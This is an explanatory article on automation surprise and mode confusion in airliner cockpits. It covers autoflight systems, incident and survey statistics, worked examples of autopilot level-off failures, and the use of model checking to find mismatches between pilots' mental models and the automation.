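# Automation Surprise and Pilot Error When Aircraft Automation Fails or Is Overridden

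## What cockpit automation does and what an automation surprise is

An automation surprise is an event in which an aircraft's automatic systems act, or fail to act, in a way the crew did not expect. The aircraft might stay level when the pilots expect it to descend, or descend faster than they intended. Often the equipment is working as designed, but the pilots believe they gave it a different instruction. In most cases, the crew is puzzled and makes a correction. A few of these events have contributed to accidents, which are then usually attributed to "pilot error", although that phrase explains little about why trained people misunderstood what their own aircraft was doing.

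Researchers in human factors, the study of how people work with machines, turned seriously to the problem in the 1970s, as microprocessors began to make it practical to automate much of what airline crews had done by hand.

### What each system does

The autopilot moves the hinged surfaces on the wings and tail that steer an airliner, to reach or hold a target such as a compass heading, an altitude or a rate of descent. The autothrottle, which Airbus calls autothrust, adjusts engine power, usually to hold an airspeed. The flight director calculates the same kind of steering as the autopilot but only displays it, as command bars on the pilot's main screen. A pilot flying by hand keeps the aircraft lined up with the bars. The flight management computer stores the route. Before departure, the crew enter or check the waypoints, the aircraft's weight and the forecast winds. The computer then calculates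 a path with heights and speeds along it, which it can pass to the autopilot and autothrottle as targets.

These four make up the autoflight system. A mode is a setting that determines what the system controls and what target it follows.

On a fly-by-wire aircraft, the pilot's stick or control column sends electrical signals to computers, which move the control surfaces. Older airliners, and still the Boeing 737, use cables and rods to connect the pilot's main controls to the machinery that moves the surfaces. Fly-by-wire computers move the surfaces even when the autopilot is off, so flying such an aircraft "by hand" still means flying it through software. Many of these aircraft also have envelope protection, which resists or prevents manoeuvres beyond set limits, such as banking too steeply or flying too slowly.

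The Sperry company built the first autopilot in 1912, and it could hold an aircraft straight and level on a set heading, according to CASA's *Safety behaviours* (2019), a training booklet from Australia's aviation regulator. Over later decades, engineers linked the parts of cockpit automation together. A briefing from the Flight Safety Foundation, an independent safety body, sorts the equipment into three generations. In the oldest, the autopilot's modes were only partly integrated with the autothrottle's, and automatic navigation covered left and right but not up and down. The next generation paired the modes completely and added vertical navigation, and the latest extends both kinds of navigation to the full range of flight. Because the modes are linked, a pilot who changes the autopilot's mode may also change what the autothrottle is doing without touching it.

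The pilot flying is responsible for the aircraft's path, either moving the controls or setting targets for the automation. The pilot monitoring talks to air traffic control, reads the checklists, watches the instruments and the other pilot's actions, and speaks up when something looks wrong. The captain and first officer commonly swap these roles between flights, though the captain stays in command. With the autopilot on, the pilot flying is mostly monitoring too. CASA traces this to the design philosophy of the 1970s and 1980s, which had the automation control the aircraft and the pilots supervise it. Designers kept to this philosophy while accident investigations kept confirming that people are poor at monitoring highly reliable machines.

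### One ordinary descent

An airliner is cruising at 35,000 feet with the autopilot and autothrottle on. Its flight management computer has already calculated the top of descent, the point from which the aircraft can come down with its engines near idle and arrive at the right height and speed. This sequence is roughly a Boeing one, and details differ between manufacturers.

The controller clears the flight down to 24,000 feet. The pilot monitoring reads the instruction back over the radio. The pilot flying turns a knob on the panel below the windscreen until its display shows 24,000, and both check the number. The aircraft stays level until it reaches the top of descent some minutes later. Then the autothrottle draws the thrust levers back to idle, and the autopilot lowers the nose to follow the calculated path.

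Then the controller asks for a quicker descent. The pilot flying presses the vertical speed button and dials in 2,500 feet per minute. The autopilot now holds that rate by raising or lowering the nose, and the autothrottle holds the speed by adjusting engine power. Shortly before 24,000 feet, without further command, the autopilot switches to a mode that gradually slows the descent and then to one that holds the altitude, and the autothrottle brings the power back up.

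The pilots and the flight management computer set the targets here, and the autopilot and autothrottle moved the controls. Only one of the mode changes came just after someone pressed a button. The current mode appears on the flight mode annunciator, a strip of short labels such as "V/S" or "VNAV PTH" along the top of the primary flight display, the screen that also shows the artificial horizon, airspeed and altitude. On many aircraft types, a box surrounds a new label for a few seconds. The panel with the knobs is a less reliable guide because its windows show the values the pilots have selected, not what the autopilot is doing with them.

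If the pilots had left the altitude window at 35,000, the aircraft would have reached the top of descent and stayed level. *Learning from Automation Surprises and "Going Sour" Accidents* (Woods and Sarter, 1998) gives two examples of how crews discover a misunderstanding. In one, the aircraft flies past the top of descent without starting down. In the other, it flies through its target altitude without levelling off.

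### What the automation is good for

Wiener and Curry (1980), in the NASA report *Flight-Deck Automation*, named three forces driving automation: cheap microprocessors, safety and money. They cited an analysis of one large American airline in which a 3% fuel saving could raise profits by 23%. Their best example of a safety benefit was the ground proximity warning system, which sounds an alarm when an aircraft is in danger of hitting terrain. Collisions with terrain fell sharply after the United States mandated the system in 1974, though pilots complained of false alarms. CASA, drawing on a list Wiener published in 1985, adds lighter workload, airliners that two pilots can fly, and more precise navigation, including curved approaches around high ground.

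Flying is also very safe. The airlines' trade association, IATA (2026), counted 51 accidents in 38.7 million flights in 2025, a rate of 1.32 per million. Its definition includes accidents that cause a death or major structural damage above a cost threshold, so many of these accidents killed nobody. There was one fatal accident per 5.6 million flights in 2021–2025, compared with one per 3.5 million in 2012–2016.

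It is harder to say how much of this is due to automation. Airbus' *A Statistical Analysis of Commercial Aviation Accidents* (2026) compares generations of jet. The newest generation, which has fly-by-wire and envelope protection, has a ten-year average of 0.04 fatal accidents per million flights, compared with between 0.12 and 0.14 for the previous one. On a companion page, *Accident Rates*, Airbus credits envelope protection with helping to cut fatal loss-of-control accidents by 91% between the two generations. These are a manufacturer's figures about a technology it pioneered in airliners, and they exclude the 2025 crash of a Boeing 787 in India, whose cause investigators had not yet determined. Newer aircraft also differ from older ones in their engines, their maintenance and the airlines that fly them. And because the older generation also has autopilots and flight management computers,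 we can learn little from the comparison about the autoflight system, where most automation surprises arise.

A Flight Safety Foundation task force found that inadequate crew interaction with automatic flight systems was a causal factor in 20% of 76 approach-and-landing accidents and serious incidents between 1984 and 1997. Because the sample includes only flights that went wrong, the figure doesn't measure how many accidents and incidents the same systems prevented.

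### How the idea developed

Wiener and Curry thought in 1980 that cockpit automation might already have passed its best point. They doubted that designers could "automate human error out of the system", and one of their cases shows why. The Nord 262, a twin-propeller airliner, had a device that sensed a loss of power in an engine and turned that engine's propeller blades edge-on to the airflow. It was meant to stop crews from shutting down the wrong engine in the rush after a failure on take-off. On a flight out of Los Angeles, a broken hose triggered the device on the right engine, which had lost no power. This led the crew to make the mistake the device was meant to prevent. They shut down the left engine, and the aircraft came down in the Pacific, with loss of life.

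Lisanne Bainbridge, a psychologist at University College London, turned such observations into a general argument in *Ironies of Automation* (Bainbridge, 1983). She describes a designer who regards the human operator as unreliable and tries to remove him. The designer automates every task he can work out how to automate and leaves the operator the rest, an arbitrary collection of tasks with little support. The automation also gives the operator two new duties, watching it and taking over when it fails.

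Taking over from an automatic system requires skills that fade without use, especially judging how far to move a control and when. It also requires a current understanding of what the process is doing, which takes time to build. Bainbridge notes that operators of manually controlled plants might arrive 15 to 30 minutes before their shift to acquire it. Someone who has only been watching an automatic system lacks both recent practice and this understanding, and has to step in when something is probably wrong and the job calls for more skill than usual.

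Monitoring automation is no easier. Laboratory studies of vigilance had found that even highly motivated people cannot maintain effective visual attention for more than about half an hour when little happens. Automatic control can also hide a developing fault by compensating for it until it no longer can. And if engineers installed the automation because it decides faster and better than a person, the person cannot check its decisions in real time and can only judge whether the results look acceptable. Bainbridge's last irony is that the most successful systems, which rarely need human intervention, may require the most spending on training.

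Bainbridge drew on earlier studies and wrote mainly about industrial process plants, with occasional examples from the cockpit. Some of the argument fits aircraft imperfectly. The half-hour limit, for example, should not be read as a measurement of airline crews, because two pilots talk to each other and to controllers rather than watching a dial alone. But confusion is harder to deal with in flight, because pilots cannot shut the aircraft down as operators can in many plants.

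The handbook chapter *Automation surprises* (Sarter, Woods and Billings, 1997) named the phenomenon, and Woods and Sarter defined it the following year as a situation in which the crew are surprised by something the autoflight system does or does not do. In their account, the surprise is the end of a process that begins with a mismatch between what the crew believe the automation will do and what it will actually do. A wrong entry can cause this mismatch, and so can an indirect mode change, in which the system switches mode on its own logic. The mismatch goes unnoticed at first. Crews generally discover it from the movement of the aircraft, seldom from the displays, and by then they may have little room to recover.

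Woods and Sarter found the potential for surprise greatest when three conditions come together:

1. The automation acts without an immediately preceding command from the pilots.
2. The pilots' mental model, their working understanding of how the automation behaves, has gaps.
3. Feedback about what the automation is doing, and is about to do, is weak.

The level-off at 24,000 feet meets the condition about uncommanded action on every flight, but it surprises nobody because every airline pilot expects it. Less common modes can surprise pilots. Training managers told Woods and Sarter that they taught a basic set of modes and left pilots to learn the rest in service, so some of the gaps in pilots' knowledge are planned. Woods and Sarter also give the mode labels on the primary flight display as an example of poor feedback. One pilot told them that "changes can always sneak in unless you stare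 at it." The labels are in front of the crew, but it takes effort to notice a changed abbreviation and more effort to work out what it means for the next few minutes. Woods and Sarter think that telling pilots to look harder generally does not help.

It makes sense that the combination matters more than any one condition. A pilot who understands a mode well will expect its next change even if the label is tiny, and a pilot who doesn't would still notice the change if the display made it obvious. The evidence for the three conditions is a pattern across simulator studies, surveys, incident reports and accident investigations, which is broader than a single experiment but does not show how much each condition adds. Woods and Sarter also decline to choose between "human error" and "too much automation" as the explanation, because a mode error requires both a person who has lost track of the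 mode and a machine in which the same input has different effects in different modes.

### Programmed and learned automation

All of this research concerns programmed automation, in which engineers write the rules. Hollnagel and Dekker (2024), in *The ironies of ‘human factors’*, set out the standard formal description of such a machine. It has a set of inputs, a set of outputs, a set of internal states, and two groups of rules:

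next state = λ(current state, input)

next output = δ(current state, input)

In the descent above, the current state was vertical speed mode and the input was an altitude close to the selected one. The rule λ gave altitude capture as the next state, and δ gave the command to raise the nose. The same state and input always produce the same result, so an engineer can later find the rule responsible. A pilot may still be surprised, because there are many states and some inputs are sensor readings that nobody in the cockpit is watching.

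With machine learning, engineers choose a general mathematical structure, often a neural network, and a training procedure adjusts its numerical values until its outputs fit a large body of examples. Once training has stopped, the system may be just as repeatable as a programmed one. But nobody wrote down the conditions under which it does one thing and not another, so there may be no such description to put in a pilot's manual. This could plausibly worsen the gaps in a pilot's mental model of the system, though the studies described here did not test that.

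The autopilots, autothrottles, flight directors, flight management computers and fly-by-wire computers of today's certified airliners are programmed rather than trained on data. Under DO-178C, the usual standard for airborne software, developers trace code back to written requirements and test it against them. This method fits trained networks badly, and regulators in Europe and the United States have published separate roadmaps for approving learned systems. Trained networks have flown on test aircraft. It is difficult to rule out from public documents that some certified airliner carries one in a minor function, away from the flight controls.

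## How often surprises happen, what starts them and how they end

Judging by a survey of Dutch pilots, an airline pilot probably meets an automation surprise a few times a year, and nearly all of these surprises end with nothing worse than a correction. The reports that American crews file after something has gone wrong give the best account of how individual surprises unfold. Both sources concern programmed automation, so neither gives direct evidence about systems built on machine learning.

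### What American crews reported

Pilots and air traffic controllers can send voluntary, confidential reports of safety problems to NASA's non-punitive Aviation Safety Reporting System. In *Understanding Automation Surprise*, Trippe and Mauro (2015) searched its database for reports from 2012 in which US airline crews mentioned the autopilot, the autothrottle, the flight management computer or a related device. The search, kept broad to miss as little as possible, returned 558 reports, and in 234 of them the autoflight system had surprised the pilots.

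Trippe and Mauro then coded each report as a sequence: what triggered the surprise, what circumstances contributed to it, what the surprising event was, how someone detected it and how the crew responded. For each step they recorded the phase of flight, who acted and how much automation was in use. They also separated the first trigger from anything the pilots did in response.

Suppose a controller changes a flight's route, a tired pilot enters the wrong waypoint, and the aircraft turns the wrong way until the controller queries the turn. The controller's instruction is the first trigger, and the wrong entry is a secondary one. Tiredness is a contributing circumstance. The turn is the problem, the query is the detection, and the pilots' actions to get back on course are the response.

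The table lists the kinds of surprise, except for one case that fitted no category. During "arrival" the aircraft descends towards the airport, and during "approach" it lines up with the runway. The last column covers only the cases in which Trippe and Mauro could identify a trigger.

| What surprised the crew | Cases | During arrival or approach | Triggered by a pilot's action |
|---|---|---|---|
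| Climb or descent path | 48 | 79% | 73% |
| Course | 35 | 37% | 71% |
| Altitude | 33 | 76% | 84% |
| Airspeed | 27 | 48% | 64% |
| Control movement, before any large deviation | 21 | 33% | 44% |
| Display fault | 14 | 36% | 54% |
| Route data vanishing from the flight management computer | 14 | 43% | 100% |
| Autopilot disconnecting | 11 | 55% | 20% |
| Part of the autoflight system failing or freezing | 11 | 27% | 44% |
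| Unexpected mode change | 10 | 50% | 56% |
| Runway radio beam (localizer) | 6 | 100% | 60% |
| Autothrottle | 3 | 0% | 33% |

In 149 of the 234 cases (64%), the aircraft's speed or position had changed substantially before the crew noticed. This fits Woods and Sarter's claim that crews tend to discover a misunderstanding from the movement of the aircraft. Only ten cases are coded as unexpected mode changes, which looks low given how much of the research is about modes. This may be because each case is coded by what surprised the crew. If a mode changed unseen and the aircraft then flew through its assigned altitude, the case would presumably count as an altitude deviation.

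Arrival and approach accounted for 55% of the surprises and cruise for only 13%, although cruise is the longest phase of most long flights. Trippe and Mauro suggest that this is because of the work pilots do near an airport, where there is more traffic, controllers change their instructions more often, and pilots reprogram the automation to keep up. Unnoticed mistakes from earlier phases also come to light there. Cruise had a larger share of component failures and display faults than of surprises overall, as one would expect if electronics fail in proportion to the hours they run.

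Reporting habits may exaggerate the pattern. In a non-punitive scheme, a pilot has much more reason to report straying from an assigned altitude near a busy airport, especially if a controller saw it, than to report a few seconds of confusion about a display at 35,000 feet.

### What came before the pilot's mistake

Trippe and Mauro could identify what triggered the surprise in 213 cases. In 140 of these (66%), it was a pilot error in operating the autoflight system. The autoflight system or other technology apparently triggered another 24%, and the weather or something else in the surroundings triggered 7%.

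Most of the pilots counted in the 66% were responding to something, so the figure doesn't measure pilot error alone. In 73 of the 140 cases (52%), they were trying to comply with an instruction from air traffic control. In another 20%, they were coping with an equipment problem. The remaining 28%, or about 39 cases, had no outside prompt. Pilots acting unprompted therefore started about 18% of all the surprises with a known trigger, while pilots who made a mistake when trying to follow an instruction started about 34%.

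Some arrival routes make this sequence more likely. These routes are strings of waypoints, many with their own height and speed limits, and Trippe and Mauro think some may be too complex for crews to fly reliably by hand. When controllers steer an aircraft onto such a route partway along or change parts of it, the pilots have to reprogram the flight management computer while flying the procedure. Trippe and Mauro argue that redesigning arrivals and approaches, and making fewer unnecessary changes, could substantially reduce automation surprises.

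That proposal is sensible, but the reports cannot show how well it would work. Controllers issue many instructions, and crews carry out most of them without trouble and without writing to NASA. To find out whether an instruction makes a mistake more likely, a researcher would need to count the uneventful ones too. Air traffic control may appear so often in the reports largely because its instructions are the usual reason crews adjust the automation.

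The division between pilots and equipment is also less certain than the percentages make it seem. Sometimes the pilot explained the cause in the report, and in other cases the analysts inferred it from the narrative and their knowledge of the system. When a pilot blamed a malfunction, the report rarely included what the mechanics later found. Trippe and Mauro also give no figure for how often two analysts agreed when they coded the same report separately.

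### Who noticed, and how crews recovered

Pilots were the first to notice the problem in 78% of cases, and air traffic control noticed before them or at the same time in 20%. Controllers noticed before the pilots in 12% of the surprises involving a climb or descent path, 24% of the altitude deviations and 63% of the course deviations.

A likely reason for the last figure is that an aircraft following a wrongly entered route looks correct from the cockpit, because it is on the line the computer is drawing. The controller is comparing its path with the route it was supposed to take. Trippe and Mauro found many cases in which the automation did exactly what the pilots had programmed it to do, and they recommend displays that show more clearly where the programmed path will take the aircraft.

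In 200 cases, the automation in use when the surprise occurred could be compared with the automation in use while the crew dealt with it. Crews went to manual control in 90 of these cases (45%) and used some form of automation in 110 (55%). In 95 cases, they kept the same level of automation throughout.

Crews' actions varied with the automation they had been using. In the vertical navigation and lateral navigation modes, the autopilot follows the path stored in the flight management computer. Pilots use the mode control panel, a set of knobs below the windscreen, to set simpler targets directly.

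| In use at the time | Cases | Kept using it | Switched to the panel | Went to manual control |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Vertical navigation | 72 | 32% | 22% | 42% |
| Lateral navigation | 36 | 56% | 14% | 22% |
| Mode control panel | 28 | 64% | n/a | 32% |

The reports don't support switching off all the automation and flying by hand every time it does something the pilots don't understand, although instructors sometimes advise this. Crews often recovered without doing so, and in some situations it would add to their work. If the flight management computer contains the wrong waypoint, disconnecting the autopilot stops the aircraft from flying there, but one pilot must then fly by hand while the other corrects the entry.

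The data support the conclusion that manual control is one option among several and that a simpler mode or a corrected entry is often enough. They do not show that the 90 crews who took manual control chose poorly, because Trippe and Mauro did not compare how quickly or how well these crews and the others recovered. Crews may have taken manual control when the deviation was larger or time was shorter, and some had no choice because the autopilot had already disconnected.

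### How often a pilot is surprised

Incident reports leave out surprises that pilots don't report. For *Automation surprise*, De Boer and Hurts (2017) surveyed 200 Dutch airline pilots and estimated that each has about three surprises a year. Surprises were more common among pilots with less flying experience, in more complex flight control modes and during duty periods longer than eight hours.

De Boer and Dekker (2017), in *Models of Automation Surprise*, use part of the survey to test two explanations of why surprises occur, and describe the sample in more detail. The pilots had a median of 7,500 flying hours, and just over half were captains. They flew Boeings, Airbuses, Embraers and Fokkers. The questionnaire asked them to think of the last time they had exclaimed something like "What is it doing now?" One pilot described programming a new approach while already on the approach, after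 which the aircraft can turn back towards the procedure's starting point. The pilot understood why this happens but was still surprised for a fraction of a second.

The median pilot in the sample made 28 flights a month, or 336 a year, so three surprises a year is roughly one every 112 flights. This estimate is crude because it combines an average with a median and assumes that every month is typical. It is also a rate per pilot, so the share of flights with a surprise would be one in 112 if both pilots were always surprised together, and about one in 56 if their surprises were independent.

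Few of the surprises had serious consequences. Fewer than 10% led to an undesired aircraft state, meaning a position, speed or attitude that the crew did not want. One pilot reported damage to the aircraft.

De Boer and Hurts estimate that a pilot has a surprise serious enough to require a report once every one to three years, while De Boer and Dekker estimate about once every three years. Three years is the better supported figure. If a pilot has three surprises a year and 10% of them lead to an undesired state, that makes 0.3 a year, or one every 3.3 years. For the interval to be one year, a third of all surprises would have to be reportable. That is more than three times the share that led to an undesired state, so it would require a much wider definition of a reportable event.

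The first difference between the Dutch pilots' accounts and the American reports is in the causes they give. Of the 180 Dutch pilots who described a surprise, 63% listed a system malfunction among its causes and 24% listed a wrong manual input. Trippe and Mauro attributed far more of their cases to pilots than to equipment. De Boer and Dekker think most of the "malfunctions" the Dutch pilots listed were misunderstandings, because certified aircraft systems rarely break. They are probably right about many of them, but they had no maintenance records to check.

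The accounts also differ on who noticed the surprise. In the survey, 89% of pilots said they had noticed it themselves, and none said that air traffic control had. This is probably because a controller's query makes a report more likely, whereas a surveyed pilot trying to remember the latest surprise may think of one that lasted only a second.

Self-selection is another problem with the estimate of three surprises a year. The researchers recruited through the Dutch pilots' union, pilots' websites and preflight briefings. *Questionnaire 'human interaction on the flight deck'*, a call for participants on a pilots' forum that appears to be for this survey, named automation surprise as the subject and invited pilots to share their experience of it. Pilots with surprises to report may have been more likely to respond, which would raise the estimate. Nobody knows whether this effect is larger than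 that of forgetting, which would lower the estimate because pilots are least likely to remember the briefest surprises.

### Larger and newer collections

The largest recent analysis, *Human Factors Associated With Startle and Surprise Events in Aviation* (Sharma and Ganuthula, 2026), covers startle and surprise in general, not only surprises involving automation. Sharma and Ganuthula searched 38,655 reports to the same NASA system, from January 2012 to March 2022, for words such as "startled", "surprised", "froze" and "panic", and found them in 2,642 reports, or 6.8%. Two researchers checked 150 of these and judged 82.7% to be genuine cases of startle or surprise. A shorter list of more specific words found only 1,037 reports, so the 6.8% depends a good deal on the choice of words.

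Not all of these are automation surprises; about a tenth of the reports concerned parked aircraft. Problems with the human–machine interface, the category closest to automation surprise, appeared in 10.5% of the flagged reports and 9.2% of the rest. That difference is too small to be statistically significant after the correction for multiple comparisons that Sharma and Ganuthula say they applied. Fatigue was more clearly associated with the flagged reports, appearing in 4.2% of them and 2.3% of the rest, which is at least consistent with the Dutch finding about long duty periods.

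Sharma and Ganuthula found the keywords in between 5.9% and 8.2% of reports from each phase of flight, with no marked peak near the airport, which seems to conflict with Trippe and Mauro's result. But Sharma and Ganuthula divided the flagged reports in each phase by all the reports from that phase, while Trippe and Mauro counted how many of their surprises occurred in each phase. Both results can be true if incidents of every kind are more common during arrival and approach.

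Du and colleagues (2025) worked from accidents instead, mining accident databases to build a Bayesian network of the factors behind automation surprises. A Bayesian network is a diagram in which arrows run from each factor to the factors it influences. Every factor has a table giving its probability for each combination of the factors that point to it, its "parents". Multiplying the relevant entries gives the probability of a whole chain of events:

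P(x₁, …, xₙ) = P(x₁ | parents of x₁) × … × P(xₙ | parents of xₙ)

Such a network can represent the kind of sequence that Trippe and Mauro describe, with one arrow from the controller's instruction to the pilot's wrong entry and another from the wrong entry to the deviation. The tables are hard to fill in. The first arrow requires the probability that a pilot makes a mistake after receiving an instruction, but Trippe and Mauro's 52% is the probability that there was an instruction when a pilot's mistake had led to a reported surprise. Accident records don't provide the required probability either, because they omit the flights on which the same instruction caused no trouble.

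Du and colleagues conclude that a model of how pilots and automation interact can help pilots become more aware of automation's risks. A network built from accident records can help identify where to intervene, but only a trial with pilots could show that the intervention works. They also propose that "human-centered artificial intelligence" could help designers, but the study has no evidence about how learned systems behave in flight.

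### Why the numbers do not give an accident risk

The risk that a flight has an accident involving an automation surprise is the product of two probabilities:

P(surprise) × P(accident | surprise)

The Dutch survey gives a rough value for the first but cannot give the second, because accidents are too rare. At 336 flights a year each, 200 pilots make about 67,000 flights. At the worldwide rate of 1.32 accidents per million flights that IATA reported for 2025, those flights would be expected to produce fewer than 0.1 accidents of any kind in a year. The survey would also miss any pilots who died in an accident.

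The NASA reports give neither probability, because they come with no total number of flights to divide by and the database evidently holds a small and unrepresentative fraction of surprises. At the Dutch rate, an airline with 1,000 pilots would have about 3,000 surprises a year, more than twelve times the number Trippe and Mauro found for all US airlines in 2012.

The Dutch survey and accident statistics together give a rough upper limit on the share of surprises that end in an accident. If every airline accident involved an automation surprise, which is certainly an overestimate, then with one surprise per 112 flights and 1.32 accidents per million flights, about one surprise in 6,800 would end in an accident. The true proportion should be lower, perhaps much lower, unless the survey greatly overestimated how often surprises occur.

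Observing ordinary flights would give a better estimate of frequency. *Evaluating Flight Crew Performance by a Bayesian Network Model* (2018) describes one method, the Line Operations Safety Audit, which collects data on the threats crews face and the errors they make during normal operations. Such an audit could count surprises, including those that ended harmlessly, over a known number of flights. It would still miss any surprise that a pilot resolved without saying or doing anything an observer could notice.

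## How the pilot's understanding and the automation's behaviour come apart

Pilots sometimes make a mode error, an input that would be right in the mode they think is active but is wrong in the mode that is actually active. The mistaken belief behind it is called mode confusion, a term that also covers pilots who know which mode is active but misjudge what it will do. Research on mode confusion concerns programmed automation, and much of it deals with the routine manoeuvre of levelling off at an assigned altitude.

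### Armed and active modes

An active mode is controlling the aircraft now. An armed mode becomes active automatically when a condition is met, such as the aircraft coming close to a selected altitude. Arming saves work because a pilot can set up a level-off several minutes ahead and then attend to something else, but it also means the autopilot will change mode at a moment the pilot did not choose.

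Sensor readings can also cause indirect mode changes, for example when an autopilot begins to climb because the aircraft is close to its maximum speed. Pizziol, Tessier and Dehais (2014), in *Petri net-based modelling of human–automation conflicts in aviation*, describe two further patterns from earlier analyses of accidents. One of the autopilot's built-in limits may prevent it from carrying out a command, or a single command may change more than the pilot intended, as when a new lateral mode also changes the vertical one. They call a mode change "hidden" if the cockpit gives no sign of it and "unseen" if the pilot misses the sign. Either way, the pilot carries on with an outdated idea of what the autopilot is doing.

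An accidental touch can have the same effect. In February 2007, the first officer of a DC-9 cruising at 34,000 feet cleaned the autopilot panel with a wet wipe and knocked the autopilot out of altitude hold into a climb mode. In light turbulence, neither pilot noticed the slow climb until the altitude alerter went off at 34,250 feet, according to the captain's report (Flight Safety Foundation, 2008).

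### A climb that does not stop at 10,000 feet

*Using model checking to help discover mode confusions and other automation surprises* (Rushby, 2002) describes a simplified version of the McDonnell Douglas MD-88 autopilot. Suppose an aircraft with a similar autopilot is climbing to 10,000 feet. The pilot has dialled 10,000 into the altitude window, which has armed the autopilot to level off there. The autopilot is in airspeed mode, so it raises or lowers the nose to hold a set speed, which currently produces a climb of 2,000 feet per minute.

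Near 10,000 feet, the autopilot will change to altitude capture mode and then to altitude hold, as in the descent to 24,000 feet. In this example it enters capture mode at 9,600 feet, which also cancels the armed level-off because the levelling-off has begun. A moment later the pilot, who wants a steady rate of climb, selects vertical speed mode at 2,000 feet per minute.

| Time | Altitude | Active mode | Level-off armed? | What the pilot believes |
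|---|---|---|---|---|
| −48 s | 8,000 ft | Airspeed | Yes | The climb will stop at 10,000 ft. This is correct. |
| 0 s | 9,600 ft | Altitude capture | No | The level-off is still armed. This is wrong but harmless, because the aircraft is about to level off anyway. |
| Just after 0 s | 9,600 ft | Vertical speed | No | The new setting affects only the rate of climb. In fact, it has cancelled the capture. |
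| 12 s | 10,000 ft | Vertical speed | No | The aircraft should be level by now. |
| 21 s | 10,300 ft | Vertical speed | No | The autopilot has failed, or the level-off never armed. |

If nobody intervenes, the aircraft will reach 11,000 feet, where the controller may have put another flight, 42 seconds after the pilot's input.

The pilot works by the rule that the altitude window determines where the climb stops and the other settings determine how the aircraft gets there. The rule was reliable until the aircraft reached 9,600 feet. If the pilot had selected vertical speed three seconds earlier, at 9,500 feet, the aircraft would have levelled off normally.

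Something very similar happened in a NASA study in which 22 airline crews flew two-hour missions in DC-9 and MD-88 simulators. Everett Palmer of NASA described the case, and Rushby retells it. The captain was climbing from 2,100 feet to 5,000. Passing 4,000, he pressed the airspeed button. Three seconds later, the autopilot entered capture mode, and a tenth of a second after that, the captain turned the vertical speed wheel to about 4,000 feet per minute. As the aircraft climbed through its assigned altitude, he said, "Five thousand. Oops, it didn't arm." He pressed the altitude hold button, and the aircraft levelled off at about 5,500 feet.

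His diagnosis was wrong, because the level-off had armed when he dialled in 5,000 feet and the autopilot had then disarmed it. Closer attention to the display could not have prevented the input, because nobody can read a changed label and stop a hand movement in a tenth of a second. It might have limited the consequences if the crew had noticed that the label for the armed level-off had gone blank and had known what the blank meant. They probably had more than ten seconds to notice it before they reached 5,000 feet.

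### When no display shows the deciding altitude

Degani and Heymann's *Pilot-Autopilot Interaction* analysed a different autopilot, in which turning the altitude knob can cancel the capture. In an example from Rushby's *Analyzing Cockpit Interfaces Using Formal Methods* (2001), an aircraft is climbing in vertical speed mode to 27,000 feet, and the autopilot enters capture mode at 25,000. As the aircraft passes 26,000 feet, the pilot dials in a new altitude.

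| New altitude | What the aircraft does |
|---|---|
| 27,500 ft | Climbs to it and levels off |
| 26,500 ft | Climbs to it and levels off |
| 25,500 ft | Descends to it and levels off |
| 24,500 ft | Climbs without limit |

The autopilot compares the new altitude with the one at which it entered capture mode, here 25,000 feet. If the new altitude is higher, the autopilot flies to it. If the new altitude is lower, the autopilot returns to vertical speed mode and keeps climbing.

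An airline crew encountered this behaviour in 1989 and reported it to NASA. They were climbing through 26,500 feet to 27,000 when the controller told them to descend to 24,000. The first officer dialled in 24,000, but the autopilot was already in capture mode, and the aircraft kept climbing at about 300 feet per minute. Neither pilot noticed until the controller asked for their altitude, which was 28,500 feet. At that rate, the climb from 26,500 feet would have taken more than six minutes.

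According to Degani and Heymann, neither the manual nor ground school mentioned the rule, and it was practically unknown to pilots. They argue that pilots could not use the rule even if they were taught it, because the altitude at which capture begins varies with the aircraft's motion and the display does not keep the value. A pilot would have to be watching for the mode change and read the altimeter at that instant.

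No amount of study would let pilots reliably predict the autopilot's behaviour from the displays. For example, two aircraft are climbing through 26,000 feet in capture mode when both pilots dial in 24,800. One autopilot entered capture mode at 25,000 feet, so that aircraft will climb without limit. The other entered it at 24,500 feet, so that aircraft will descend to 24,800. The displays can look the same in both cockpits, so a mental model based on them must give the same prediction for both aircraft, and it will be wrong for one. Rushby concludes that the design is flawed, as did the crew who made the report.

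Degani and Heymann say that some pilots blame themselves for such surprises, while others report a fault in the aircraft's log and mechanics then find nothing wrong with the autopilot. This may explain some of the "system malfunctions" that Dutch pilots often listed in De Boer and Dekker's survey.

### Searching for mismatches by computer

Model checking can find problems like these before an aircraft flies. The analyst describes the automation as a state machine, leaving out almost everything except its modes, and the pilot's mental model as a second, simpler state machine. A program runs the two together through every possible sequence of events and stops if they no longer match.

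For the MD-88 problem, Rushby uses two variables for the autopilot: the active mode, which has four possible values, and whether a level-off is armed. The pilot's model has one variable, whether to expect a level-off. It changes when the pilot presses the button that arms or disarms the level-off and when the aircraft reaches its altitude. Capture mode does not appear in it. The two machines agree as long as this statement is true:

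pilot expects a level-off = (level-off armed) OR (active mode is altitude capture)

The right-hand side describes the cases in which the autopilot is actually going to level off. The program takes the starting state, applies each event that could happen next and records any new combination it reaches. It repeats this with each new combination until the statement fails or nothing new turns up. There are at most 4 × 2 × 2 = 16 combinations here, so the search has to end. It found a failure in 0.24 seconds on a 400 MHz computer:

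1. The pilot arms the level-off. Both sides of the statement are true.
2. The aircraft comes near its altitude. The level-off disarms, but the autopilot is now in capture mode, so both sides are still true.
3. The pilot selects vertical speed. The right-hand side becomes false, and the left-hand side stays true.

This sequence surprised Palmer's captain. Rushby, Crow and Palmer (1999), in *An Automated Method To Detect Potential Mode Confusions*, use diagrams to show why the pilot's model seems adequate beforehand. The autopilot has one state in which a level-off is armed and another in which it is flying the capture, but the pilot thinks of both as a single state, "we are going to level off". This causes no trouble until the pilot selects vertical speed or airspeed, which is harmless in the armed state but cancels the level-off in the capture state.

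Before Rushby ran this search, Nancy Leveson and Palmer had found the flaw by examining a specification by hand. They had proposed keeping the level-off armed until the aircraft reached its target altitude, but warned that this might conflict with other requirements. When Rushby ran the search on the repaired design, it found a new mismatch that they had not reported. Pressing the altitude hold button now disarmed the level-off, but in the pilot's model it stayed armed.

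He changed that too, and the next search found another problem. If the pilot pressed the arming button a second time during the capture, the level-off would disarm but the aircraft would level off anyway. A further change made the autopilot ignore the button during a capture, and the two machines then matched in all seven reachable states. The best argument for the method is probably that fixing one surprise can easily create another, and once the model existed, checking each fix took a fraction of a second.

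Real autopilots have many more states, and analysts have to simplify them. Rushby leaves out the laws of motion, for instance, so the program also examines impossible sequences, such as reaching an altitude before coming near it. For the kind of property he checks, this omission can produce false alarms, but it does not hide a mismatch that a more realistic model would contain. He also says he does not know whether his description matches the real MD-88.

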